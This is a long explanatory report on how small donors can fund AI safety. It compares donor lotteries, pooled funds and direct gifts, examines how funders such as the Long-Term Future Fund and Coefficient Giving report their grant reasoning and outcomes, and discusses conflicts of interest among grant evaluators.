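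Shulman (2016), in *Donor lotteries*, pointed out that a larger sum also makes it possible for the winner to ask for proposals, pay for a new position, and get more time from charities and experts. He organized the first lottery with Paul Christiano, who backed it with money from his own donor-advised fund. Eighteen people put in a total of $45,650. The draw used a random number that an American government agency publishes every minute, so neither man could influence the result. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who had put in $5,050 and had an 11% chance, won in January 2017.

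Entrants don't have to fill the pot themselves, because a backer can take the unsold chances. *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (Baka, Kuhn and Buonanno, 2024) describes a lottery in which 21 donors paid $108,578 towards a $200,000 pot. There was a 54% chance that one of them would win, in which case the backer would have to add the remaining $91,422. If none of them won, the backer would get control of their $108,578. On average, the backer neither gains nor loses.

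### What entrants have to assume

A lottery makes sense if $100,000 can do at least 20 times as much good as $5,000. That is plausible for AI safety as a whole, because $100,000 is less than 0.01% of what funders expect to give in 2026 and the winner can divide it among several groups. It is less plausible for a donor who wants to support one small project. In Shulman's example, an organization with a $50,000 budget would much rather have $10,000 for certain than a 10% chance of $100,000. He recommended lotteries mainly for reaching sums between $50,000 and $500,000, and thought they were least suited to donors with local knowledge.

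Entrants also need some trust in one another, though less than they may expect. In the example with 20 donors, each has a 95% chance of losing control of $5,000 and a 5% chance of gaining control of the other donors' $95,000. The average loss and the average gain are both $4,750, so on average no money moves from one donor's causes to another's. Neel Nanda therefore argues that it doesn't matter who else enters, and that betting on a fair roulette wheel would work just as well.

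Shulman made an exception for entrants who would fund harmful projects and do more harm per dollar with a larger sum. This exception matters in AI safety, where people often disagree about whether a project helps or harms. A gift of $5,000 might do nothing for a reckless project that $100,000 would get started. Lorenzo Buonanno, who won a $500,000 lottery, listed the unilateralist's curse among the more serious drawbacks of donor lotteries.

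### Can a random winner beat a professional?

AnonymousEAForumAccount (2025), in *Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort*, objected that a lottery picks its evaluator by chance, while a fund picks its managers for their ability. The critic doubted that a typical entrant could beat a manager at EA Funds after 40 hours of research, but thought it much more plausible after about 500. At $50 an hour, 500 hours cost $25,000, so a winner with $150,000 would have to do 17% more good than the fund to justify the work.

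Nanda replied that winners who find nothing better can give the money to a fund. If winners judge their own ability correctly, the lottery should do at least about as well as the fund. The critic worried that winners would overrate themselves, and saw no evidence that they were deferring to EA Funds.

Buonanno's experience partly supports both sides. With $500,000 to give, he could reasonably ask knowledgeable people whether particular funds were reliable. He learned that one probably wasn't, and thinks he might otherwise have donated to it. But he says he learned what "theory of change" meant only after winning, and a professional would have known that from the start.

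Kaufman (2022), in *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries*, worried that entering a lottery is harder to explain to a friend than giving directly to a charity, since a donor who loses may seem to have gambled the money away. He also doubted that the extra research would change much, because when he had larger sums of his own to give, he spent little more time on the decision and chose the same places he would have chosen with less.

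Christiano answered that in the two cases he knew best, the winners chose very differently than they would have otherwise. He suggested that entrants give about 10% of their money directly, which keeps them thinking about charities and gives them something to tell their friends.

### What the winners funded

Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, won $100,000 in the 2017 lottery and described his decisions in *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018). He wrote mainly for other donors, because several of the groups he chose still needed money. He explained his philosophical views and how he had searched for groups to fund, and listed the measures he would use to judge the grants later.

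The best-known lottery grants from an AI safety researcher went only partly to AI safety. He supported four organizations: AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop; the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which works partly on AI; ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a global disaster; and Wild-Animal Suffering Research.

*Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners* (2021) estimates that the four grants were worth between 0.5 and 4 "particularly valuable" research papers. It puts the value of Gleave winning, rather than another entrant, at between −0.05 and 0.5 such papers. The author thought the other entrants also seemed intelligent and savvy, but raised this estimate after learning that Gleave had joined the Long-Term Future Fund. These figures are educated guesses, and the author warns readers not to take them too seriously.

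Telleen-Lawton's grants were less related to AI. In *Donor lottery debrief*, he describes supporting an effective altruism group in the Czech Republic and, more than three years after the draw, a project to forecast the spread of Covid-19.

AnonymousEAForumAccount found no published report from any lottery after 2018–19, so outsiders can't tell how much of the later money reached AI safety or what it achieved. Larks replied that a winner's research improves the grants even if nobody else reads it. Requiring reports might also discourage people from entering. *Should donor lottery winners write reports?* describes a decision to enter despite disliking the prospect of having to write a report as Gleave did.

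### The lotteries have stopped

Giving What We Can had run 16 donor lotteries since 2018, with $4.7 million in winnings, according to its *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025). Its list of draws, *Donor Lottery*, shows pots of up to $2 million in 2022 and 2023, but only $100,000 in 2024 and $200,000 in January 2025. The organization had been looking for new backers and said it would probably offer larger pots if it found them.

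The January 2025 draw was the last. Giving What We Can ended the program that April to focus on persuading people to pledge part of their income. It discussed a handover with EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism, but as of December 2026 neither appears to have restarted the lottery.

Donors can still organize one themselves, as Buonanno suggested in December 2025. Shulman's instructions come down to four steps:

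1. Find someone with a donor-advised fund whom all the entrants trust. The fund's provider has no legal duty to follow the winner's wishes, so the arrangement relies on reputation.
2. Give each entrant a range of numbers in proportion to their donation, and announce which future public random number will decide the draw.
3. Pay in the money before the draw.
4. Let the winner research the options and recommend grants.

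Because the money sits in a donor-advised fund, the winner can't use it for political contributions or to help a researcher informally.

### What a pooled fund offers

In a pooled fund, fund managers choose the grants, rather than a lottery winner who may be an amateur. When EA Funds launched its new AI fund, it argued that individual donors tend to find groups with communications staff and good connections, which often need more money the least. Fund managers also see small projects that never advertise, compare thousands of applications, and have a system for checking and paying grantees.

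In return, donors give up control. They can't refuse a grant they dislike, and the managers they trusted may leave. In 2026, both public funds that Giving What We Can had recommended for reducing catastrophic risks announced that they were closing.

### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

In spring 2026 EA Funds' new director, Loïc Watine, announced in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* that he was hiring full-time leaders for the Long-Term Future Fund. He admitted that some applicants had waited too long for decisions and that the funds had done too little fundraising. His model was EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund, whose yearly donations grew from about $3 million to $10 million in just over a year under full-time leadership. That growth shows that full-time staff can raise more money, but it doesn't show whether they choose better grants.

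The fund's part-time managers then decided to step back. Caleb Parikh, who led them, gave several reasons:

- They had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Oliver Habryka, for instance, had started Lightcone Commons.
- Legal risk had already led Parikh to limit grants to individuals, and it affected other grants he especially liked, such as those to companies and projects close to policy. He thought the Centre for Effective Altruism's caution was reasonable but didn't want to work within it.
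- Few funders supported AI safety when the fund began in 2017. Several now make large numbers of grants for research, policy and career changes.
- He didn't think a shortage of evaluators' hours was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thought the field more urgently needed to notice important ideas that others had missed and act on them.

Parikh's last reason conflicts with what Coefficient Giving's staff say, which is that the field is extremely short of grantmakers. Each view could be right for some of the money. More evaluators can clear a backlog of good applications, as Coefficient's growth suggests, but they can't make up for a lack of good projects. Parikh's argument is therefore stronger for the billions that may come from AI companies' employees than for the applications that waited months at his own fund.

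The managers treated the remaining balance as money that donors had entrusted to them personally. They planned to direct up to three-quarters of it themselves, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and to give the rest to the new fund. The new fund's share came to about $1 million, which left the managers in control of roughly $3 million. Because Habryka runs Lightcone Commons and was also one of the fund's managers, the platform waived its 5% fee, which would have been about $150,000 on the $3 million.

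### Why Longview closed its public fund

Longview Philanthropy launched the Emerging Challenges Fund in August 2022. More than 2,000 people contributed, and the fund granted over $3.5 million. Longview later announced that it was closing the fund, explaining that a public fund covering several causes needs sustained attention and that Longview's strength was advising major donors. The final round includes gifts received by September 30, 2026, and Longview planned to publish a last report on the fund's grants by the end of that year.

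The decision makes sense for Longview. In 2025, the fund's donors gave an average of about $690 each, so two new clients giving Longview's minimum of $1 million a year could bring in more than all those small donors combined. But small donors lost access to grantmakers who now work mainly for the rich.

### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026. Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, leads it full-time, with Parikh as an adviser. The fund mostly supports technical safety, governance, and related work such as training and forecasting. It considers projects on biological or nuclear risks only where they involve AI, which makes it narrower than the Long-Term Future Fund.

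EA Funds argues that the new fund is needed because AI safety will soon have more money than organizations able to use it. Founding an organization often means giving up a safe job for months of uncertain fundraising, and a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a trial project happens. Large funders often don't make grants that small. The fund expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal.

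The $1 million seed grant would pay for 20 grants of $50,000 each, a size well within the typical range given in Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund*. If only one grant in 20 is a great success on average, there is a 36% chance that none of these 20 will be, so the first results will be weak evidence of how well the team chooses. EA Funds asks donors to judge the fund by its quarterly reports instead of its launch announcement.

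### The choice for a donor with $5,000

| | Self-organized lottery | Pooled fund | Direct gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the grants | One entrant, drawn at random | Professional or part-time managers | The donor |
| Donor's research | 2 hours on average (a 5% chance of 40 hours) | Enough to choose a fund | Up to 40 hours |
| Availability in December 2026 | Needs other entrants and a trusted account holder | Open, but the main new AI fund has no record yet | Open |
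| Lobbying groups | Generally excluded if the money is in a donor-advised fund | Depends on the fund | Possible |
| Main danger | A winner who overrates his or her own judgement | Managers who choose badly or leave | Choosing the groups that are easiest to find |

Giving directly makes the most sense for donors who know something that funders don't, such as how good a former colleague's research is, or who want to support lobbying. Other donors can try to do as well as a large foundation by copying it. *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin* suggests paying part of a grant that a very large donor would otherwise make, then asking that donor to give that much less. This works in principle, but a foundation has little reason to rewrite a grant agreement for $5,000.

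For donors without special knowledge, a fund is probably most practical, since a lottery now takes considerable work to set up. Those who valued the Long-Term Future Fund's old managers could consider the ARM Fund, where some of them plan to continue making grants part-time. Giving What We Can also lists the Transformative AI Fund and the Founders Pledge fund as promising, but it hasn't evaluated them and so recommends neither.

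The Transformative AI Fund's first report should be out in a few weeks, but waiting for Giving What We Can's evaluation would delay the donation until 2027, when far more money may be reaching the field and another $5,000 would probably matter less.

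## What funders publish about their reasons and results

EA Funds has asked donors to judge the Transformative AI Fund by its quarterly reports. Payout reports like these list a fund's grants, sometimes with the reasons for them. Two of the field's older funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving, now explain much less about each grant than they used to, and neither regularly reports how all its grants turned out.

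### The long write-ups of 2019

Some of the fullest explanations are in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a report on 21 grants worth $875,150. The manager who was most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote and signed its entry. Oliver Habryka wrote that he had tried to give the reasons that really persuaded him, even where others would have been easier to defend in public.

One of Habryka's entries covers Alex Turner, a PhD student who received $30,000 partly to study how to limit an AI system's side effects on the world. Habryka admired Turner for teaching himself the mathematics, publishing his ideas early and asking for criticism. But he thought this line of research was very unlikely to solve the core problems, and he recommended the grant only because researchers he trusted were excited about it. He asked readers not to take the grant as an endorsement of the research.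 He also said he was least sure about the $10,000 grant for Orpheus Lummis to study before a PhD, and admitted he had not had time to look closely at the references.

Other entries were less revealing. Alex Zhu gave almost the same two reasons for three grants of $30,000 each: the applicant's research directions were promising, and Zhu learned a lot from every conversation with him. Zhu wrote that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would assess the work, but didn't specify what result would count as a success.

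In November 2019, Habryka explained in *Long-Term Future Fund* that the managers no longer had time to write as much as before and could offer only short explanations. By the Long-Term Future Fund's report for late 2021, some entries gave only a purpose, such as speakers and events for a $22,570 grant. Others still gave reasons. Evan Hubinger wrote that he supported a $305,000 summer fellowship run by PIBBSS because strong mentors wanted to take part, but that he worried the fellows, who came from other fields, might not stay in AI safety.

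Asya Bergal, who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, stopped requiring detailed reports and switched to a public database of grants. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, she wrote that she had hoped individual managers would publish their own explanations, but that in hindsight it was obvious they wouldn't unless she actively encouraged them.

The fund later resumed its reports, but with less detail. One report covered 327 grantees in 13,000 words, about 40 words each, and only 15 grants got more than a sentence. *Long-Term Future Fund*, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, covered the 11 months to March 2024. By August 2026, the fund had not published a payout report for a long time.

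### Short pages and bare sums

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made a similar change earlier. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that its staff would no longer write in detail about every grant. They still did so for some, including the 2017 grant to OpenAI. In *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants*, Grilo (2024) looked at the largest grant in each of the funder's 30 focus areas. These grants averaged $14.2 million, and 23 of the 30 were explained in one paragraph.

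According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, communications staff draft the text and the person who investigated the grant approves it. The grantee sometimes also reviews it. This process should catch factual errors, but it is unlikely to produce a frank account of a grantee's weaknesses.

The table compares what outsiders can read in each funder's records. The private Longview report is there for contrast.

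| Record | Grant | Reasons | Doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2019 | Alex Turner, $30,000 | Detailed praise for how he learns and works | The manager doubted the research direction |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2021 | PIBBSS fellowship, $305,000 | Strong mentors | Fellows might leave the field |
| Coefficient Giving, early 2024 | Typical of its largest grants | One paragraph | Little room for any |
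| Longview's public fund, 2023 | ARC Evals, $220,000 | A strong plan and early work with OpenAI and Anthropic | None |
| Longview's private reports | Typical recommendation | A written case, for donors only | The best case against the grant, with forecasts |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | PIBBSS, $1,014,000 | None | None |

Giving What We Can wrote the public report on ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and quoted Longview's reasons. It also told donors that the group could use millions of dollars more over the following 18 months. This helps donors judge room for more funding, but they also need to know what could go wrong.

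The Survival and Flourishing Fund's entry for PIBBSS lists the sums from each track, the $994,000 it offered as a matching pledge, and the purpose, "general support." A later funder could check Hubinger's 2021 worry by finding out what the fellows did next. The recommenders may have done this before directing more than $1 million to the group, but the list doesn't show whether they did.

Berger (2025) warned in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Coefficient's public grants database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. These donors supplied about 15% of the money Coefficient raised or directed in 2024, and roughly a fifth, or more than $200 million, in 2025. As Coefficient attracts more donors, the public may see a smaller share of its decisions.

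### Why the explanations shrank

The growth in the number of grants explains much of the change at the Long-Term Future Fund, which made nearly eight times as many grants in the year to March 2023 as in 2020. In the discussion of Grilo's count, Linch Zhang, one of two full-time employees at EA Funds, said the fund made about 200 grants a year. Zhang didn't want to write 500 to 1,000 pages about them and doubted that this would be a good use of time. Bergal thought the fund had to choose between adding to public knowledge and making more good grants, and she preferred making more grants. Her preference was reasonable for a fund with a backlog, but it left donors with less evidence that the extra grants were good.

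Open Philanthropy's reasons for its funding decisions became harder to explain. Karnofsky had spent more than 70 hours on two posts about why AI risk was a good cause for donors, and they still only outlined the case. The full case depended on many conversations with experts, so readers outside the field could seldom offer useful criticism. Program officers had also stopped writing one document for both colleagues and the public. This saved them time, but other staff had to do extra work for every public explanation.

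EA Funds made public reports optional after several people said the reports had put them off applying. An applicant might worry about a future employer seeing the report, for example, or need money for mental health care. From January 2022 to April 2023, 11% of the money the Long-Term Future Fund recommended was for grants with no public report. In the next reporting period, Zhang and colleagues left out 13 grantees who had received a total of $529,819 and withheld the names of 25 others who had received a total of $790,251.

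Donors objected, especially after FTX collapsed. One suggested publishing totals by type of grant, such as $100,000 for mental health support, without names. A new head of EA Funds replied that the organization referred private grants to private funders, and that its funds were mostly for donors willing to rely on the managers' judgement. A commenter pointed out that Giving What We Can was recommending these funds to "most people," who can't easily assess the managers. EA Funds says that it will include private grants in the published totals of the new Transformative AI Fund, which partly meets the donors' objection.

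Publicity can also help a grantee's opponents. A funder that describes a plan to change a law gives the other side time to prepare. Some of Open Philanthropy's grantees lived under governments that had targeted people who run charitable projects. In 2023, Open Philanthropy also stopped naming most individual recipients on its grant pages.

In *Closing the LTFF*, Caleb Parikh gives legal risk as one of his reasons for stepping back. This risk seems to have affected which grants the Long-Term Future Fund made more than how it described them. In 2021, the fund passed two grants to a private funder because of doubts about whether a charity could pay for them, but it still published the reasons for both.

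Funders may also fear embarrassment. A commenter on Grilo's post predicted that if Open Philanthropy published its internal analyses, readers would find mistakes, call the work irresponsible and cite it as proof of bad leadership. The commenter, who had seen some of the analyses and thought they were pretty good, argued that removing every error would not be worth the effort.

Others answered that GiveWell publishes detailed calculations, has dropped whole programs after its early reasoning proved too optimistic, and still has a good reputation. GiveWell has an easier task, though, because it looks for charities it can justify with public evidence. Another commenter wanted funders to publish sections of the original applications, which would take almost no extra work. But one grantmaker who had shared applications by default found that applicants held information back or had to write a second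 version for the public.

A fund could limit the writing involved by explaining only a random sample of its grants. If it makes 200 grants a year and writes one page about each of 20 chosen at random, it writes 20 pages instead of 200. Donors would also get a fairer picture of the managers' reasoning than from grants the managers pick as highlights.

### Sempere's check on 28 grants

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, checked what had become of 28 grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere skipped five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. For the other 23, he briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and consulted few other people. He aimed to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fifth of the time.

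| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40% and found it disappointing, though he thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. In his table, however, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and the rate would be 74% if all six grants with very little information also succeeded. The range is wider when measured by money, from 41% to 76%, because those six grants averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the others.

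When Sempere followed up on some of the grants, he learned of work that was unpublished or hard to find, so finding nothing online did not mean that a grantee had done nothing. He also found that grantees did significantly better if they already had experience in the kind of work they proposed. A fund could choose more reliably by weighing this experience, but it would then favor people who could afford to do the work unpaid first.

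He published only two of the individual assessments:

- Robert Miles received $39,000 for his AI safety videos. They had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, at a cost of roughly 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after giving credit to Miles's other supporters. But he could not tell whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors.
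- A community center in Moscow received $50,000. Its organizer said that the grant had kept it open until 2020, when it became financially independent. Sempere rated it as successful as expected, but he depended heavily on the organizer's account.

Readers can't check 21 of the 23 verdicts because Sempere kept those assessments private. His reasons were that a bad review could hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk, and that his judgements were speculative enough that some might be wrong. He showed the assessments to some of the fund's managers, and a few found them at least somewhat useful.

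Another weakness is that Sempere judged what was "expected" without comparing the results with forecasts from the time of the grants, so he had to decide afterwards what would have been reasonable to expect. Even so, his study covers failures as well as successes, which makes it more informative than a list of a fund's best grants. He was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done something similar.

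### How Open Philanthropy follows up

Open Philanthropy once expected to publish a thorough review of each grant's results. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, explained why it dropped the plan. Its staff make many long-shot grants, so they learn little from one failure. If a grant had a 50% chance of working and it failed, they may have no reason to change their minds. Staff instead call grantees about every six months and publish what they learn only when it seems especially informative.

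This is a good reason not to draw lessons from one grant, but a large group of grants can be very informative. Suppose staff give each of 100 independent grants a 50% chance of success and only 30 succeed. If the forecasts were right, the chance of a result that bad would be less than one in 10,000. Coefficient has made hundreds of AI grants, so it could test its judgement this way.

Davis did report one disappointing grant, though it was outside AI safety. It funded a program to help 150 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States, but the program reached only 58. Open Philanthropy declined to renew the grant. Two of the participating farms later obtained another 59 visas, so the program may have had a more lasting effect than its staff first thought.

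Open Philanthropy staff can also record forecasts when they recommend a grant. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analyzed these forecasts across all of the funder's causes. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 forecasts, of which 1,345 were ready to score, and they had marked 743 of those as true or false.

Prieto used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, and someone who said 70% every time and was right 70% of the time would score 0.21.

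Staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events they thought 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. They seemed overconfident when they were at least 90% sure, since only slightly more than half of those forecasts came true. However, there were only eight such forecasts. Staff were weaker at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Prieto reported that most forecasts took seconds or minutes to make, and wasn't sure that spending longer on them would be worthwhile.

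These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The person who made a forecast usually scored it too, and could unintentionally interpret an unclear result generously. Staff had not yet scored 487 forecasts that were due, and these may differ from the scored ones. Some forecasts were about the funder's own opinions, such as an 80% chance that staff would want to renew a grant. Prieto didn't publish separate results for AI safety or for individual grants, so donors can't use the figures to tell which AI grants went well.

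GiveWell has done a similar exercise for its own grants. It studied the 198 results then available from 660 forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023. It called its score reasonable but concluded that its forecasting still needed a lot of work to be really useful.

### The yearly reviews for 2024 and 2025

Coefficient's yearly reviews cover its strategy more than the results of particular grants. In the review for 2024, Berger admitted that the organization had spent too slowly on technical AI safety, at roughly $50 million that year. It had struggled to hire senior staff, and disappointment with earlier grants had kept it cautious for too long as AI progress made the research more useful. He also thought it had probably been too slow to hire someone for AI information security. On policy, he had not foreseen how strongly opponents of AI safety rules would organize, and wondered whether some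 advocates had gone too far.

These admissions are useful, but Berger didn't say which earlier technical grants had disappointed his staff or why. He said that grantmakers record and track forecasts, but he gave no scores. He also praised Epoch AI a month before its co-founder left to help start Mechanize. A review published soon after the work it covers can easily miss how a grant turns out.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) returns to one of these problems, slow spending. Coefficient had planned to give at least $40 million through a call for technical safety proposals, and the call helped it more than triple its technical safety giving to $157 million in 2025. The increase shows that Coefficient fixed the slow spending, but it is too early to know what most of the new grants achieved.

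Berger's main AI example of an older grant is the mentoring program MATS. Coefficient first funded MATS in 2019, with $250,000, when some students were running it as a side project. The first group had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

The early grant looks very good in hindsight. But MATS accepts only 4 to 7% of applicants, and some of those it accepts would probably have found safety jobs without the program. To estimate the program's effect, an evaluator would need to know what happened to applicants who narrowly missed a place. Berger also doesn't say what Coefficient expected from the first grant, or how many similar grants from that period failed.

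For several years he had half expected AI progress to slow down, but he wrote that people who predicted rapid progress had been much more accurate. That matters for Coefficient's strategy, but it doesn't show how well its staff choose grantees.

### What six funders make public

The table covers six funders that have published information about their AI safety grants. "None found" means nothing of the kind appears in the public records described here.

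| Funder | Forecasts for each grant | Follow-up on every grant | Failures or mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Overall scores only, in 2022 | None found | Some, mostly about strategy |
| Long-Term Future Fund | None found | None found, though Sempere studied two early rounds | A few disguised examples |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | None found | None found | None found |
| Longview Philanthropy | Shared with donors privately | None found | None found |
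| Founders Pledge | None found | None found | None found |
| Manifund | None found | None found | A few named grants |

None of the six funders appears to publish a forecast for each grant or to follow up publicly on every grant. Three have written about failures or mistakes. Longview Philanthropy's report on its public fund for 2025 describes all six grants the fund made that year, but only in general terms and before most results were available.

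Funders may know much more than they publish. Coefficient's staff, for instance, score old forecasts when they consider renewing a grant. These private records can improve a funder's decisions, but they don't help a small donor choose between funds.

### How to design a sound retrospective

A better review would begin before the funder pays the grant. For Maya, the fictional graduate who wants to work on safety tests, the grantmaker could write down a 60% chance that she publishes a test within a year, a 20% chance that an outside group uses it within two years, and a 50% chance that she is working in AI safety at that point. Someone else should keep a dated copy. Otherwise, if her test fails but she gets a good job, the grantmaker may later remember the grant as a bet on her career.

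The review should then include every grant, or a random sample if there are too many. Sempere's results show how much a few missing grants can matter. If a grantee won't talk or can't be found, the reviewer should count the outcome as unknown and show how the results would change if it were a success or a failure.

Rejected applicants can help show what a fund's grants achieved, but only if they are similar to the grantees they are compared with. Suppose 60% of a fund's grantees work in AI safety two years later, compared with 30% of the people it rejected. The grants may have caused this gap, or the fund may have picked people who would have stayed in the field anyway. Comparing applicants who scored just above the fund's threshold with those who scored just below it would give a better estimate, because these applicants were about equally promising. If the figures for these two groups were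 48% and 42%, the estimated effect of the grants would be six percentage points.

The Long-Term Future Fund's records would suit such a comparison. Its threshold changed during 2023, so applicants with the same score could get different decisions. The comparison would still be useful even though some rejected applicants will have found other funders, because donors want to know what difference this fund made. If rejected applicants did just as well without its money, it made very little difference.

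The main obstacle is the small number of applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 48% and 42% by the usual statistical standards, the fund would need nearly 1,100 people in each group. It received only 878 applications in the year to March 2023, and most were probably not close to the threshold. Detecting a gap of 20 points would take fewer than 100 people in each group, so a review could still find large effects, and several funders could pool their records to look for smaller ones. A fund that can't afford to support all its borderline applicants could also choose among them at random, which would make the two groups even more alike.

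Neither Sempere nor any of the funders' reviews above compared funded applicants with rejected ones. Zhang comes closest, describing rejected projects in disguised form, but doesn't systematically compare their results with those of grantees.

The judges should come from outside the fund and, where possible, not know which applicants received grants. They would also need access to private reports, since Sempere missed work that he couldn't find online. At least two people should judge each case independently, because reviewers often disagree. If two judges had each spent an hour on each of the fund's 263 grants from the year to March 2023 and each of 200 rejected applications, they would have needed 926 hours in total. At $50 an hour, that is about $46,000, or 0.5% of the $9.1 million the fund gave away.

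The Transformative AI Fund is starting with too little money for a precise comparison. It could still record a score for every applicant and a forecast for every grant from the beginning. This would take little effort, and nobody could reliably reconstruct the scores and forecasts later.

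## Conflicts of interest among evaluators

Independent evaluators are hard to find in AI safety because most people who know the work well also run, advise or take money from groups that need evaluating. An evaluator has a conflict of interest when their judgement about how to use someone else's money could benefit them, their friends or their employer. A conflict gives donors a reason to check for bias, though it doesn't prove there is any. Familiar examples include Giving What We Can's evaluation of a fund it had started and the personal ties behind the 2017 grant to OpenAI.

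### Recommenders who lead applicant groups

Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, the chief executive and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), were two of the six Main Track recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. MIRI applied to that round and was awarded $1.607 million.

SFF used a recusal rule in the second round of 2021. Recommenders declared their conflicts at the start and voted on each one. Someone with a conflict could answer questions about the organization concerned but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not give it money. Oliver Habryka served in that round, which also funded his own organization, Lightcone Infrastructure. SFF's public rules for 2025 and 2026 don't mention recusal from funding one's own organization, so outsiders can't tell whether the old rule still applies.

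The 2025 figures are consistent with such a rule. The Main Track, where Bourgon and Soares served, supplied only 3% of MIRI's award. Zvi Mowshowitz, who served on the Freedom Track, has ties to Lightcone Infrastructure and considers it the best place to donate. His track supplied $26,000 of Lightcone's $1.311 million, or 2%. But SFF doesn't publish each recommender's contribution, and the other recommenders on those tracks may have preferred different groups.

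Mowshowitz thought in 2021 that barring people from funding their own groups mattered less than one might expect, because other recommenders often made up the difference. The rule matters most when a group has only one supporter. In the invented round described earlier, Ben was the only recommender who valued Saltmarsh. If Ben ran Saltmarsh, recusal would cut its grant from $200,000 to nothing. If his friend ran it and the rule didn't cover friendship, Saltmarsh would keep the full grant. Mowshowitz, describing the process without endorsing it, listed getting close to insiders without creating a clear conflict of interest among the things that helped applicants in 2021.

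A rule also has to define what counts as a recommender's own group. In 2025 SFF recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, including $251,000 from the Main Track. Half of the total was to pass through MIRI as a host charity. The money was for the program's research, so MIRI's leaders may have had little to gain, but a strict rule would still have kept them out of the decision.

Speculators, who make the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) fast early grants, can have the same conflict. The fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025) names 18 of about 40 speculators, including Soares, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Habryka. Before the 2025 round ended, MIRI had received $215,000 in speculation grants and Lightcone Infrastructure $150,000. SFF doesn't publish who approved them.

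Some SFF recommenders are also speculators, and SFF's stated rule is to exclude their ratings when it scores their own speculation grants. Suppose Alice makes a $50,000 speculation grant, and the recommenders later judge it to be worth as much as $33,000 of the round's best spending. Tallinn repays speculators at three times that value, so Alice gets $99,000 back in her budget. If she could use her own ratings to raise the value to $50,000, she would get $150,000. The rule doesn't prevent two speculators from rating each other's grants generously.

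### Reviewers who list their own groups

Zvi Mowshowitz opened his 2025 list of nonprofits with Balsa Research, which he runs, in a section for organizations he described as "literally me". He gave Balsa his highest confidence rating. It is trying to repeal the Jones Act, which restricts shipping between American ports, and he doesn't plan to have it work on AI. He also listed his own blog but stressed that it didn't need the money.

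Readers can easily ignore those two entries. The entry on Lightcone Infrastructure is harder to ignore, because the ties that give Mowshowitz a conflict of interest also give him a lot of knowledge about the organization. He disclosed that he sits on the board of its former parent organization, publishes on Lightcone's website, LessWrong, and has known everyone involved for a long time. Readers who discount his praise entirely lose some information, but he can't tell them how much to discount it.

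His disclosure also doesn't name the donors who pay for him to write full-time. He says they never try to influence his decisions, but readers can't check whether any of them have a stake in the groups he recommends.

### Earning a share of the money

Habryka raises money for Lightcone Infrastructure and also runs Lightcone Commons, a platform where other funders choose grants. Some of the donors he might ask for money are also potential customers of the platform. Lightcone Infrastructure costs about $3 million a year to run, partly covered by income from its conference venue. SFF offered $500,000 of its 2025 award to Lightcone Infrastructure as a matching pledge at 25 cents per dollar, so Lightcone Infrastructure had to raise $2 million elsewhere to collect the full $500,000.

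He chooses most of the platform's evaluators himself, so an evaluator who wants to be invited may hesitate to criticize Lightcone Infrastructure. Funders can limit this problem by bringing their own evaluators, and everyone on the platform can see each evaluator's ranking by default. The launch terms don't appear to include a rule on grants to Lightcone Infrastructure.

The platform's 3% fee would bring in $600,000 on a $20 million round, before any discounts. Evaluators get 2%, so one who directs $5 million can earn up to $100,000. The rate is the same for every project, so an evaluator has no financial reason to prefer one grantee over another. But the fee rewards evaluators for persuading funders to give more, and to give now. In 2021 SFF's recommenders could advise holding money for a later round, and Mowshowitz thought that any one of them, given the whole budget, would have handed back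 a substantial part. An evaluator on a 2% fee would lose $20,000 by advising a funder to hold $1 million for later.

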